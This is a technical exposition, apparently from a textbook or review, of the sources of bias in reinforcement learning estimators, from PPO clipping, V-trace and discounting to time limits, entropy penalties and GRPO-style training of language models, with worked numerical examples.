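Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, found another problem at the end of the data. When only n steps remain, the longest available estimate receives its own weight plus all the weight meant for longer ones, a total of lambda^(n−1). With lambda = 0.95 and ten steps left, that is 63 per cent instead of the usual 3 per cent, so the balance between bias and variance shifts even though lambda stays the same. A simple correction of the weights substantially improved results on Lunar Lander, a landing task with a strong reward at the end.

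In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, lambda tended to work best slightly below 1. The best values were between 0.92 and 0.99 for pole balancing, averaged over 21 random seeds, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker, with nine runs. When the same robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. They report that lambda = 0 caused too much bias to work.

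The critic's error also changes during training, because every policy update changes the values it should predict. Su and colleagues bound the resulting feedback by a term that grows with the square of the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's and vanishes at lambda = 1. The bound assumes, among other things, that the critic can represent the true values, so it supports a fast-learning critic in principle but does not give a safe ratio for a large neural network.

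### Why taking the maximum overestimates

Q-learning's targets can be biased upward even when each value estimate is correct on average. The target includes the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be one with positive error.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger estimate equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average has mean 0 and the distance has mean 2/√π ≈ 1.13, so the expected maximum is 0.56. With ten such actions it is 1.54. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves the general case: the highest estimate is never below the estimate of the truly best action, so its expected value cannot be below the true maximum.

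The error affects decisions because some states have more noise, or more actions, than others. Suppose an agent can either stop for a guaranteed reward of 0.3 or move to a state with the two worthless actions. With gamma = 0.9, the estimated value of moving is 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.51 on average, so the agent tends to move. If each estimate is the average of three readings, the value of moving drops to 0.29 and stopping looks slightly better. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) reports this pattern in a similar problem, where going right ends the game and going left leads to one of several other states. Q-learning had a high probability of going left early in training, and the effect faded with more episodes.

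When a neural network approximates the values, more data may not remove the error, because its estimates for some actions can stay wrong however many samples it is trained on. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that DQN substantially overestimated values in some Atari games.

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates from separate data. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. The noise that made an action look best in the first set is absent from the second, so the result is, on average, the true value of the chosen action. For the two worthless actions this is exactly 0.

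The double estimator can underestimate the maximum, since the first set sometimes picks an inferior action. Suppose the actions have true values of 1 and 0, with the same noise as before. The first set picks the wrong one 24 per cent of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, while the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The double estimator has the larger bias here, even though it uses twice the data. Given all of that data, the ordinary maximum would average 1.08.

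Double Q-learning still converges to the optimal policy when values are stored in a table. With approximation, *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can create several stable solutions that are not optimal. Double DQN, the version for neural networks, picks the action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy. The two copies share much of their history and therefore many of their errors, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this a partial remedy. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) treats the bias as something to adjust, because neither overestimation nor underestimation is always better. The algorithm keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the smallest, so adding estimates moves the result from overestimation towards underestimation.

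### Learning from another policy's data

REINFORCE is unbiased only for data from the current policy. Reusing older data reduces the need for new experience, but the old policy chose its actions with different probabilities. Suppose it picked X 90 per cent of the time, and we want the value of a new policy that picks X half the time. The plain average of the recorded rewards is 0.98, while the new policy's true value is 0.9.

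Importance weights remove this bias. Each reward is multiplied by pi(a|s)/mu(a|s), where mu is the policy that collected the data, so actions that mu chose less often than pi would count for more. Here X gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and Y gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is the expected reward under pi.

Long episodes make the correction very noisy, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its actions. If the agent faces this choice ten times in a row, the product still averages 1, but its variance is about 27,000. The product is close to zero in most samples and very large in a few.

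Engineers therefore truncate the weights. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, needed such a method for a system in which many machines collect experience while a central learner updates the policy, so that the data always lag a few updates behind. Their method, V-trace, trains the critic towards

V̂(s₀) + Σ gamma^t · (c₀ c₁ … c_{t−1}) · rho_t · delta_t,

where delta_t is again the temporal-difference error. Both rho_t and c_t are importance weights with a ceiling, which we can call rho-max and c-max, and rho-max must be at least as high as c-max.

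The ceiling on rho determines which policy's value the critic learns. At the solution, the weighted error rho_t · delta_t averages to zero in every state. The old policy takes action a with probability mu(a|s), and multiplying this by the truncated weight gives min(rho-max · mu(a|s), pi(a|s)). The zero-average condition is therefore the Bellman equation of a third policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to these minima. The critic learns the exact value of this policy, which lies between the old and new policies. The example works out as follows.

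| rho-max | Probability of X in the policy the critic evaluates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 (the old policy) | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.925 |
| 5 or more | 0.50 (the new policy) | 0.90 |

This bias can affect earlier decisions. If the agent could take a guaranteed reward of 0.95 instead of entering this state, the new policy should take it, but with rho-max = 1 the critic's estimate makes entering look better. The other ceiling, c-max, affects only the speed and variance of learning. The proof covers values stored in a table. The bias disappears when the two policies are the same, because all the weights are then 1.

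Espeholt and colleagues tried rho-max values of 1, 10 and 100. A value of 1, which gives the most bias, worked best. They also compared V-trace with simpler corrections on five tasks in a simulated 3D world, averaging the three best of 24 hyperparameter settings. When half of each batch came from a replay buffer, V-trace scored highest on four tasks. In a laser-tag game it scored 34.5, compared with 26.4 for a version that weighted only the policy update and 2.8 for no correction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an analysis in which the variance of V-trace, even with truncation, stays bounded only if the program mixes some fresh data into the replayed data.

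### Clipping in PPO

PPO collects a batch of data with one policy and then uses that batch for many small updates. At the first update, the data come from the current policy, so the gradient has no bias beyond that of the advantage estimates. Every later update uses data from a policy that the agent no longer follows.

Döring and colleagues compare PPO with the full correction, which multiplies together the ratios of new to old probability for all actions up to the current one and uses the new policy's advantages. PPO uses only the current action's ratio, r, and the old policy's advantages. It therefore estimates the effect of following the old policy to some state, taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one.

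Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it picks X twice in a row, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected return is p₁p₂, so its slope in p₁ is p₂. If both probabilities were 0.5 when the batch was collected and updates have since raised them to 0.6, the true slope is 0.6, but PPO's average estimate is still 0.5. The error of 0.1 equals the change in p₂. Döring and colleagues prove more generally that, with exact advantages, the bias is at most a constant times the distance between the current parameters and those used to collect the data.

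To limit that distance, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − epsilon, 1 + epsilon) · Â ),

where clip moves r to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside, and epsilon is typically 0.2. A sample with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once r exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once r falls below 0.8. All other samples contribute in full. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) explains why the minimum matters: without it, a sample would also lose its gradient when r had moved out of the range in the harmful direction, and nothing would pull it back.

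V-trace keeps a sample at reduced weight, whereas PPO's clipping removes it from the gradient. Clipping also does not correspond to evaluating a single intermediate policy, because whether a sample is removed depends on the sign of its estimated advantage, and that estimate is noisy.

The problem with X and Y shows the effect of this noise. The batch comes from p = 0.5, the baseline is 0.9, and updates have pushed p just above 0.6, so r is above 1.2 for X and below 0.8 for Y. With exact advantages, every sample would drop out and the policy would stop changing. With sampled payoffs, the advantage is +0.6 or −0.4 for X and +0.4 or −0.6 for Y, and only the −0.4 samples of X and the +0.4 samples of Y still contribute to the gradient. The average gradient is −0.4, although the true slope is +0.2, so these samples push the policy back into the range. The bias only delays learning here, because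 the next batch starts again with r = 1.

A smaller epsilon is not always more cautious. Su and colleagues' upper bound on the bias includes a clipping term proportional to (1 + 1/epsilon)² for a given average distance between the old and new policies. Reducing epsilon from 0.2 to 0.1 raises that factor from 36 to 121, since more samples can drop out while the policy moves just as far. The actual bias may be much smaller, but the bound suggests that engineers should limit how far the policy moves and not rely on a narrow clipping range alone.

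Schulman and colleagues compared several values of epsilon on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping averaged 0.76 with epsilon at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, largely because the trained policy did far worse than a random one on one task. The unclipped version was also biased, because it too reused old data with a single ratio and old advantages, and nothing kept its policy close to the one that collected the data.

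## How discounting, time limits and regularisers change what is optimised

Extra rewards can change the objective, and so can choices that look like technical settings, such as the discount factor, the time limit on episodes, or a penalty that keeps the policy random or close to an older one. If a designer makes such a change deliberately and says so, others can judge the agent by the stated objective, but they will use the wrong objective if nobody notices the change.

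### The discount factor

J has so far included a discount, but in many tasks people care about the plain sum of rewards. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that most practitioners measure performance by this undiscounted return, even though they train with gamma below 1. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, describe a case where the two objectives disagree. An agent can either take a reward of 1 immediately or collect a reward of 2 two steps later. With gamma = 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, so always taking the 1 is optimal under the discounted return, but it is the worst possible policy under the undiscounted return.

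Any gamma above 0.71 corrects this choice, but even at gamma = 0.99 the agent prefers the reward of 1 if the reward of 2 arrives 69 or more steps later. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policies stop changing once gamma exceeds some threshold. Designers rarely know this threshold in advance, because it depends on the delays and rewards in the task.

Sometimes a discount is part of the task itself. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) uses the fact that discounting by gamma is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − gamma after every step. A gamma of 0.99 therefore suits a machine with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step.

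More often, gamma makes learning easier. *AdaGamma* (2026) distinguishes gamma's role in defining the objective from its role in damping the errors that pass from one value estimate to the next. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) defines the goal as the undiscounted return and treats gamma as an algorithm parameter that trades bias against variance. A gamma below 1 then biases the estimator, whereas it would be part of the target if the objective J itself included the discount.

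Discounting biases the objective but can still improve undiscounted return. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on simulated robots with five discount factors from 0.95 to 1, with 30 runs per setting, and scored it by undiscounted return. A value below 1 always worked best. Lower variance explains only part of this. When they gave the critic extra sampled next states for each update, which should reduce noise, performance held up at gamma = 0.99 but dropped significantly in four of six tasks at gamma = 1. They infer that values that depend on the distant future are harder for networks to represent.

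### The missing gamma^t

When J does include the discount, its exact gradient is

grad J = E[ Σ gamma^t · Q(s_t,a_t) · grad log pi(a_t|s_t) ],

with the sum running over the steps of an episode. Most code keeps the discount inside Q but leaves out the factor gamma^t, which is why late visits count at full weight.

Thomas pointed out this omission in 2014, but also explained that the corrected algorithms learn almost nothing from late steps. At gamma = 0.99, for example, step 500 gets a weight of 0.007. Thomas considered these algorithms of little practical value unless maximising the discounted return is absolutely critical.

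One of Thomas's tests shows the effect of omitting gamma^t. The state moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the agent does, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the action and the state. The policy has a single parameter, its average action. Without discounting, the best value is about 0.5, the middle of the range. With gamma = 0.5, nearly all the weight falls on the first few steps, and the best value is 0.01. The algorithms corrected to include gamma^t found the new optimum, while those without it stayed near 0.5, as if every step counted equally. Thomas also proved that, in tasks that never end, natural-gradient methods without gamma^t follow the gradient of the average reward per step under a condition that holds, for example, when the policy does not affect which states the agent visits.

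When the policy does have such influence, the update may not follow any objective at all. Nota and Thomas prove this with two states. In the first, the agent continues with probability sigma(theta₁) and otherwise ends the episode. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability sigma(theta₂) and otherwise nothing. The function sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and its slope, sigma', is always positive. The discounted return is gamma · sigma(theta₁) · sigma(theta₂), and the common update changes the two parameters in the direction

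F₁ = gamma · sigma'(theta₁) · sigma(theta₂),

F₂ = sigma(theta₁) · sigma'(theta₂).

The exact gradient has a factor gamma in F₂ as well, because the agent reaches the second state one step later.

If F₁ and F₂ were the slopes of some function, differentiating F₁ by theta₂ would give the same result as differentiating F₂ by theta₁, because the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. But the first result has a factor gamma that the second lacks, so they differ by

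(1 − gamma) · sigma'(theta₁) · sigma'(theta₂).

This is positive for every policy when gamma is below 1, so no such function exists.

Adding up the slopes along a path makes the contradiction easier to see. For a real objective, the sum is the total rise, which cannot depend on the route. Suppose both probabilities start near 0 and end near 1. The sum is 1 if theta₁ rises before theta₂, but gamma if theta₂ rises first.

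This agent still reaches the best policy, because both slopes are always positive. But the omission can do harm when several states share parameters. In the most extreme example from Nota and Thomas, gamma is 0, and the policy picks action 1 with the same probability p in every state. Every episode includes the two choices that affect the rewards.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, reward at once | +1 | −1 |
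| Second choice, reward at once | −2 | +2 |
| Second choice, reward one step later | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing action 1 gives a discounted return of 1 and an undiscounted return of 99. Always choosing action 2 gives −1 and −99, the lowest possible values of both. Yet the exact average update favours action 2. The first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) to this update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so the total is −2p(1 − p). This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so p falls towards 0 and the returns approach −1 and −99.

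The update fails because it treats the second choice inconsistently. With gamma = 0, the discounted objective gives no weight to that choice, while the undiscounted objective includes its delayed reward of 100. The common update gives the choice full weight but evaluates it only by its immediate reward.

The same thing can happen at gamma = 0.99. Suppose the second choice comes 100 steps after the first, and the delayed reward another 500 steps later. At the second choice, the delayed reward of 100 is worth 0.66, so action 2 looks better by 2.69. At the first choice, action 1 is better by 2. The update again moves towards action 2, even though always taking action 2 gives the lowest return, discounted or not, of all policies that use the same p everywhere.

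In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas limit their theorem to exact average updates, summed over whole episodes under the current policy. The theorem does not directly cover replayed data, entropy terms or the objective that PPO maximises for a fixed batch. They also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library. All eight omit gamma^t, but only one of the papers that introduced them mentions this, and two make false claims about the gradient. Nota and Thomas accept the omission as valid if a paper acknowledges it.

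### How much the omission matters

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, offers a more favourable reading, in which the common update is a biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient. For any gamma, the undiscounted return equals

Σ d(s) · V(s),

where V is the discounted value. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus 1 − gamma for each expected later visit. By the product rule, the gradient of this sum has one part that comes from changes in V and another that comes from changes in d. The first part is the common update. The second, which the update leaves out, reflects how the policy affects which states the agent visits, and it is proportional to 1 − gamma. In the two-state example, the missing part is (1 − gamma) · sigma'(theta₁) · sigma(theta₂), exactly what F₁ needs to become the undiscounted slope.

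Nota proves that the undiscounted gradient goes to zero during training if 1 − gamma shrinks at least in proportion to the step size. Training may still reach a suboptimal policy. Nota also acknowledges that standard neural networks rarely satisfy the smoothness condition the proof assumes.

The error can be large even when 1 − gamma is small, because the quantity that multiplies 1 − gamma can grow with the length of the episode. In the example with a delay of 500 steps, 1 − gamma is only 0.01, but the update still points the wrong way. Gamma has to be close to 1 relative to the delays in the task. However, *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), which splits a related gradient in a similar way, warns that discount factors very close to 1 lead to high variance.

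The problem disappears if gamma is 1 or every episode lasts one step, because gamma^t is then always 1. It also disappears if the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state, because a state's weight then affects how fast the policy improves there but not which action is best. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this tabular case the average update approaches the best discounted return with any constant step size, provided, among other conditions, that an episode can start in any state.

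The biased update can be faster than the exact one. Wang and colleagues compare the two updates' errors late in training, with the same step size and assuming that each state has a single best action. The ratio of the biased update's error to the exact update's error is the average, over all states, of a state's discounted share of visits divided by its undiscounted share. If two states have discounted shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and undiscounted shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is (1.33 + 0.5)/2 = 0.92, so the biased update has 8 per cent less error.

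Neural networks share parameters between states, so the result for tables does not apply to them. Pan and colleagues examined a network learning to balance a pole. Early in training, its first layers gave similar representations to states that need different actions, so the weighting of states matters. The remedies they found reduce this bias in practice. Among the optimisers, RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each parameter, made a clear difference, while momentum alone made hardly any.

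Leaving out gamma^t can also help a network learn. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a corrected version that includes gamma^t on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of them, even when they measured the discounted return. They suspected that training on late steps helps the network learn useful features. To test this, they restored gamma^t for the policy but used the late steps to train a second output of the same network. This version beat the corrected one in all 8 cases and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5.

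They then reversed the sign of every reward after the point where gamma^t fell below 0.05. The late steps barely counted towards the discounted return, but their rewards favoured the opposite behaviour. Ordinary PPO lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases. The usual shortcut therefore works best when good behaviour late in an episode resembles good behaviour early on.

### Time limits

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes termination, in which the agent reaches a state that ends the task, from truncation, in which the time limit runs out. After a termination no further reward is possible, so the value of the final state is 0. After a truncation the agent could have continued, so the program should use the critic's estimate of the rewards the agent would have collected.

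Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and gamma is 0.99. If it never falls, its value at every step is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A program that treats the time limit as a real ending gives the last step a target of 1 instead of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The return is 9.6 with 10 steps left and 63.4 with 100 steps left. An agent that cannot observe the clock cannot distinguish these moments, so it learns an average, which is 57 over an episode of 200 steps. If the robot could also switch itself off for a final reward of 80, it would do so, even though staying upright is worth 100.

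Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, correct this by using the critic's estimate at every timeout and a value of 0 only at real endings. With this correction, a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the same correction raised the total reward of legged robots by about 10 to 20 per cent.

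The opposite mistake is to ignore a time limit that belongs to the task, when the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues describe an agent that can wait, which gives no reward, or jump, which gives a reward of 1 and then −1 for every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent without a clock can do no better than never jump. When they gave the hopping robot a clock and episodes of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This is right for a 300-step task, but it would make a robot that is supposed to keep going fall over.

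In a small gridworld, what an agent learns depends on how it treats timeouts. Episodes last at most three steps, one goal pays 50, another pays 20, and every move costs 1. An agent with a clock heads for the nearest goal if it has enough time and otherwise stays put. An agent that uses value estimates at timeouts heads for the more rewarding goal, which is optimal if time is unlimited. The standard agent has no clock and treats timeouts as endings. It always heads for the nearest goal, even when it cannot get there in time, so its policy is not optimal for either the time-limited or the unlimited task.

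Mishandled timeouts also make stored experience misleading, because the chance of a timeout in a given state depends on the agent's policy at the time. In another grid task, Pardo and colleagues found that when timeouts were mishandled, performance averaged over 30 runs deteriorated quickly as the replay buffer grew. Buffer size hardly mattered with correct handling.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that the treatment of time limits often goes undocumented, although it affects the final policy. OpenAI Gym, long the standard interface between agents and environments, did not clearly separate timeouts from real endings, which made them easy to confuse. Its successor, Gymnasium, reports them separately. *Jaxnasium* (2026) also saves the last observation of each episode. Its environments restart automatically, so a program without that observation might mistakenly use the value of the next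 episode's first state.

### Entropy and KL penalties

Algorithms that reward randomness usually measure it by the entropy of the policy, −Σ pi(a) · log pi(a), which is zero if the agent always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. Others penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, ref, and measure the distance by the KL divergence,

KL(pi‖ref) = Σ pi(a) · log( pi(a)/ref(a) ),

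which is zero only if the two policies are identical.

For a single choice with rewards r(a), the agent then maximises E[r(a)] − beta · KL(pi‖ref), where beta sets the strength of the penalty. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Define

pi*(a) = ref(a) · exp(r(a)/beta) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(a) = beta · log( pi*(a)/ref(a) ) + beta · log Z. When we insert this into the objective, the reference policy cancels, leaving

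beta · log Z − beta · KL(pi‖pi*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when pi equals pi*. The unique optimum is therefore pi*, the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/beta) and rescaled. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that rewarding entropy is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform. With an entropy weight of alpha, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r/alpha).

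Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the entropy coefficient alpha is 0.5. Their weights are e² = 7.39 and 1, so the better action gets a probability of 0.88. An agent that learns perfectly still chooses the worse action 12 per cent of the time. Its regret under the task reward is 0.12, but with the entropy term it scores 1.06, compared with 1.00 for always choosing the better action.

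A reference policy can make the agent pick the better action even less often. If the reference policy picks that action only 10 per cent of the time and beta is 0.5, the optimal policy picks it 45 per cent of the time. Lowering beta to 0.1 raises this to 99.96 per cent. But if the reference policy never picks an action, the optimal policy never picks it either, whatever the reward.

The optimum changes in this way only if the reference policy stays fixed. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the penalty measured the distance from the policy at the start of each update. Such a penalty limits how far the policy moves in each update but does not change where training ends. For example, two actions start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, with beta set to 0.5. If the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round, the probability of the better action rises to 0.88,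 then 0.98, then 0.998.

In longer episodes, penalties on later choices affect earlier ones. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the optimal policy in each state as the reference policy times exp(A/beta), where the advantage A includes all future penalties. With an entropy reward, the agent therefore also gains by reaching states where it can act at random. Suppose it can end the episode with a reward of 1 or move to a state with ten actions that all give zero reward. With an entropy weight alpha of 0.5, choosing uniformly among the ten earns an entropy reward of 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, which is worth 1.04 one step earlier if gamma is 0.9. The optimal policy then moves to the zero-reward state 52 per cent of the time.

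Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) found in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that maximising entropy improved exploration and robustness in control tasks, but led to failure in those that need precise policies with little randomness.

Reducing the penalty may not produce the policy given by the formula. If outputs are judged only as valid or invalid, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to valid outputs as beta shrinks, with their relative frequencies unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that if a network cannot represent this distribution, training tends to collapse onto a few valid outputs instead.

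A designer who wants varied behaviour, or wants the agent to stay close to a trusted policy, can make the penalty part of the stated goal. Choosing the better action 88 per cent of the time is correct under that goal. If the penalty only serves to help exploration, its weight should fall to zero before training ends, and the usual limits of temporary guidance apply.

### Reward clipping

Clipping replaces every reward outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. The DQN team clipped the rewards in Atari games to between −1 and 1 during training, so that the same learning rate would suit games with very different scores. This does no harm if all the non-zero rewards in a game have the same size, but otherwise it can change which action is best. For example, a 20 per cent chance of a reward of 10 is worth 2 on average, more than a certain reward of 1, but after clipping it is worth only 0.2.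 More data cannot correct this, because the agent never receives the original reward. The DQN team disclosed the clipping and reported the actual game scores, so readers could see how well the agents did at the original task.

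## Bias in reinforcement learning for language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There is no discounting (gamma = 1), so leaving out the factor gamma^t changes nothing, and the target objective J is the success probability p averaged over prompts. Even in this setting, popular training methods can optimize a different objective.

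### Group relative policy optimisation

PPO needs a critic, which for a language model can be about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and every token of answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean) / std,

where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out, the objective then applies PPO's clipping to each token, averages over the tokens of each answer, and averages over the group.

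Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. Averaging over tokens divides each advantage by the length of the answer, so each token in a 100-token right answer has a weight of 0.0173.

### Subtracting the group mean

The group mean serves as a baseline, but it includes the reward of the very answer it helps to judge, and a baseline must not depend on the action. The harm is slight. If b_i is the average reward of the other G − 1 answers, then

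R_i − mean = (G − 1)/G · (R_i − b_i).

The model writes each answer independently, so b_i, the mean reward of the other answers, is a valid baseline and R_i − b_i gives an unbiased gradient. In *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) call the version with the ordinary group mean biased because its expected gradient is (G − 1)/G times the true one, where G is the number of answers in the group. With eight answers, the average update is 12.5 per cent too small but points in the right direction, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates. The factor would distort training only if group sizes differed between prompts, because prompts with smaller groups would then count for less.

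Some papers use "bias" for the sampling error of a single group. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a group happens to score below the policy's true average, all its advantages are too high. The paper calls this a systematic bias at the level of individual samples, but also states that the error averages to zero over all groups. By the definition used here, this error is variance, and larger groups reduce it.

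Garg and colleagues also object that graded rewards can give a wrong answer a positive advantage. If four wrong answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75, so the last one has an advantage of 0.75. An unbiased gradient should favour that answer, because its reward is the highest. The problem lies in the grades, which often come from another language model and may be poorly calibrated. Garg and colleagues raise the baseline to a fixed threshold whenever the group mean is lower. With a threshold of 0, all four advantages are negative, and probability moves to answers outside the group.

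A fixed threshold is a valid baseline and the group mean is nearly one, so switching between them changes the expected gradient only slightly. Any benefit from switching must come mainly from the path that learning takes, as in the experiments by Chung and colleagues, where a higher baseline kept agents from settling too early. Garg and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate candidate solutions. After training on coding, it did better on mathematics than a model trained with GRPO, and after training on mathematics, it did better on coding.

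*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) calls the group mean a biased estimate of value for every token after the first. It is a biased estimate of V, since the chance of success is higher halfway through a promising solution than at the start. But an error of any size in the baseline leaves the gradient unbiased, so a better estimate would only reduce variance.

The method proposed by Parthasarathi and colleagues biases the gradient. It passes each token's advantage back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by lambda at each step. Because all tokens in an answer share one advantage, the only effect is to give earlier tokens more weight. With lambda = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token answer counts about 99 times as much as the last, whereas the exact gradient weights them equally. They still report an average gain of more than three points over GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks.

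### Dividing by length

The exact gradient weights each answer by its advantage. GRPO also divides this weight by the answer's length, as if the reward for an answer were (R − mean)/length. This penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, though it never turns a penalty into a reward.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a prompt with equal probability: a right answer of 100 tokens, a wrong answer of 100 tokens and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Both wrong answers have an advantage of −1/3, so without division by length they become less likely at the same rate. Dividing by length gives each token of the long wrong answer a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer, the parameter for the short wrong answer then falls 3.25 times as fast as the one for the long wrong answer, so a growing share of the model's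 mistakes are long. Among right answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that it comes from pretraining, where text is packed into blocks of fixed length and dividing by that length does no harm.

The effect also appears in other training methods. In experiments in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers. However, length bias does not explain every difference between these kinds of training. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares how right and wrong answers contribute to accuracy and reports the same trends after the researchers removed the length bias.

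### Dividing by the standard deviation

For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is sqrt(p(1 − p)). In a large group the measured value is close to this, so for each prompt GRPO follows

grad p / sqrt(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(sqrt(p)). GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin(sqrt(p)) over prompts instead of the average of p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. A small gain in success probability has a weight of 2.0 on a prompt with p = 0.5, but 4.6 on a prompt with p = 0.05 or p = 0.95.

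Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so they differ only when raising the success probability p on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose an update raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 on a hard prompt and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.42 on a medium one. The average success probability falls from 0.275 to 0.26. But 2 arcsin(sqrt(p)) rises by 0.19 on the hard prompt and falls by only 0.16 on the medium one, so the update increases GRPO's objective.

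Small groups weaken this effect. If all answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. With p = 0.05 and eight answers, this happens about two-thirds of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that the expected update at p = 0.05 is 54 per cent of its large-group value, compared with 93 per cent at p = 0.5. The two weights become about 2.5 and 1.9, so the hard prompt counts for a third more than the medium one instead of more than twice as much.

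Bay and Yearick examined this effect using 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one model. With large groups, prompts with a success rate below 10 or above 90 per cent account for 13.9 per cent of the total update without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 per cent.

On the same problems, 44 per cent of groups of eight would contribute nothing. A GRPO variant called DAPO discards such groups and samples replacements. If the replacements come from new prompts, the relative weights of prompts stay the same, because the discarded groups had no effect. But if a program keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, very easy and very hard prompts gain weight, even without the division by the standard deviation.

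### Dr. GRPO and the arguments about it

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"). It uses R_i − mean as the advantage and replaces the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. The expected gradient is then a constant times the true gradient, as long as the data come from the current policy.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics and testing it on five benchmarks. With both algorithms, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. They kept growing with GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but not with Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks. Accuracy was about the same. Answer length also grew less with Dr. GRPO on a Llama model with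 3 billion parameters.

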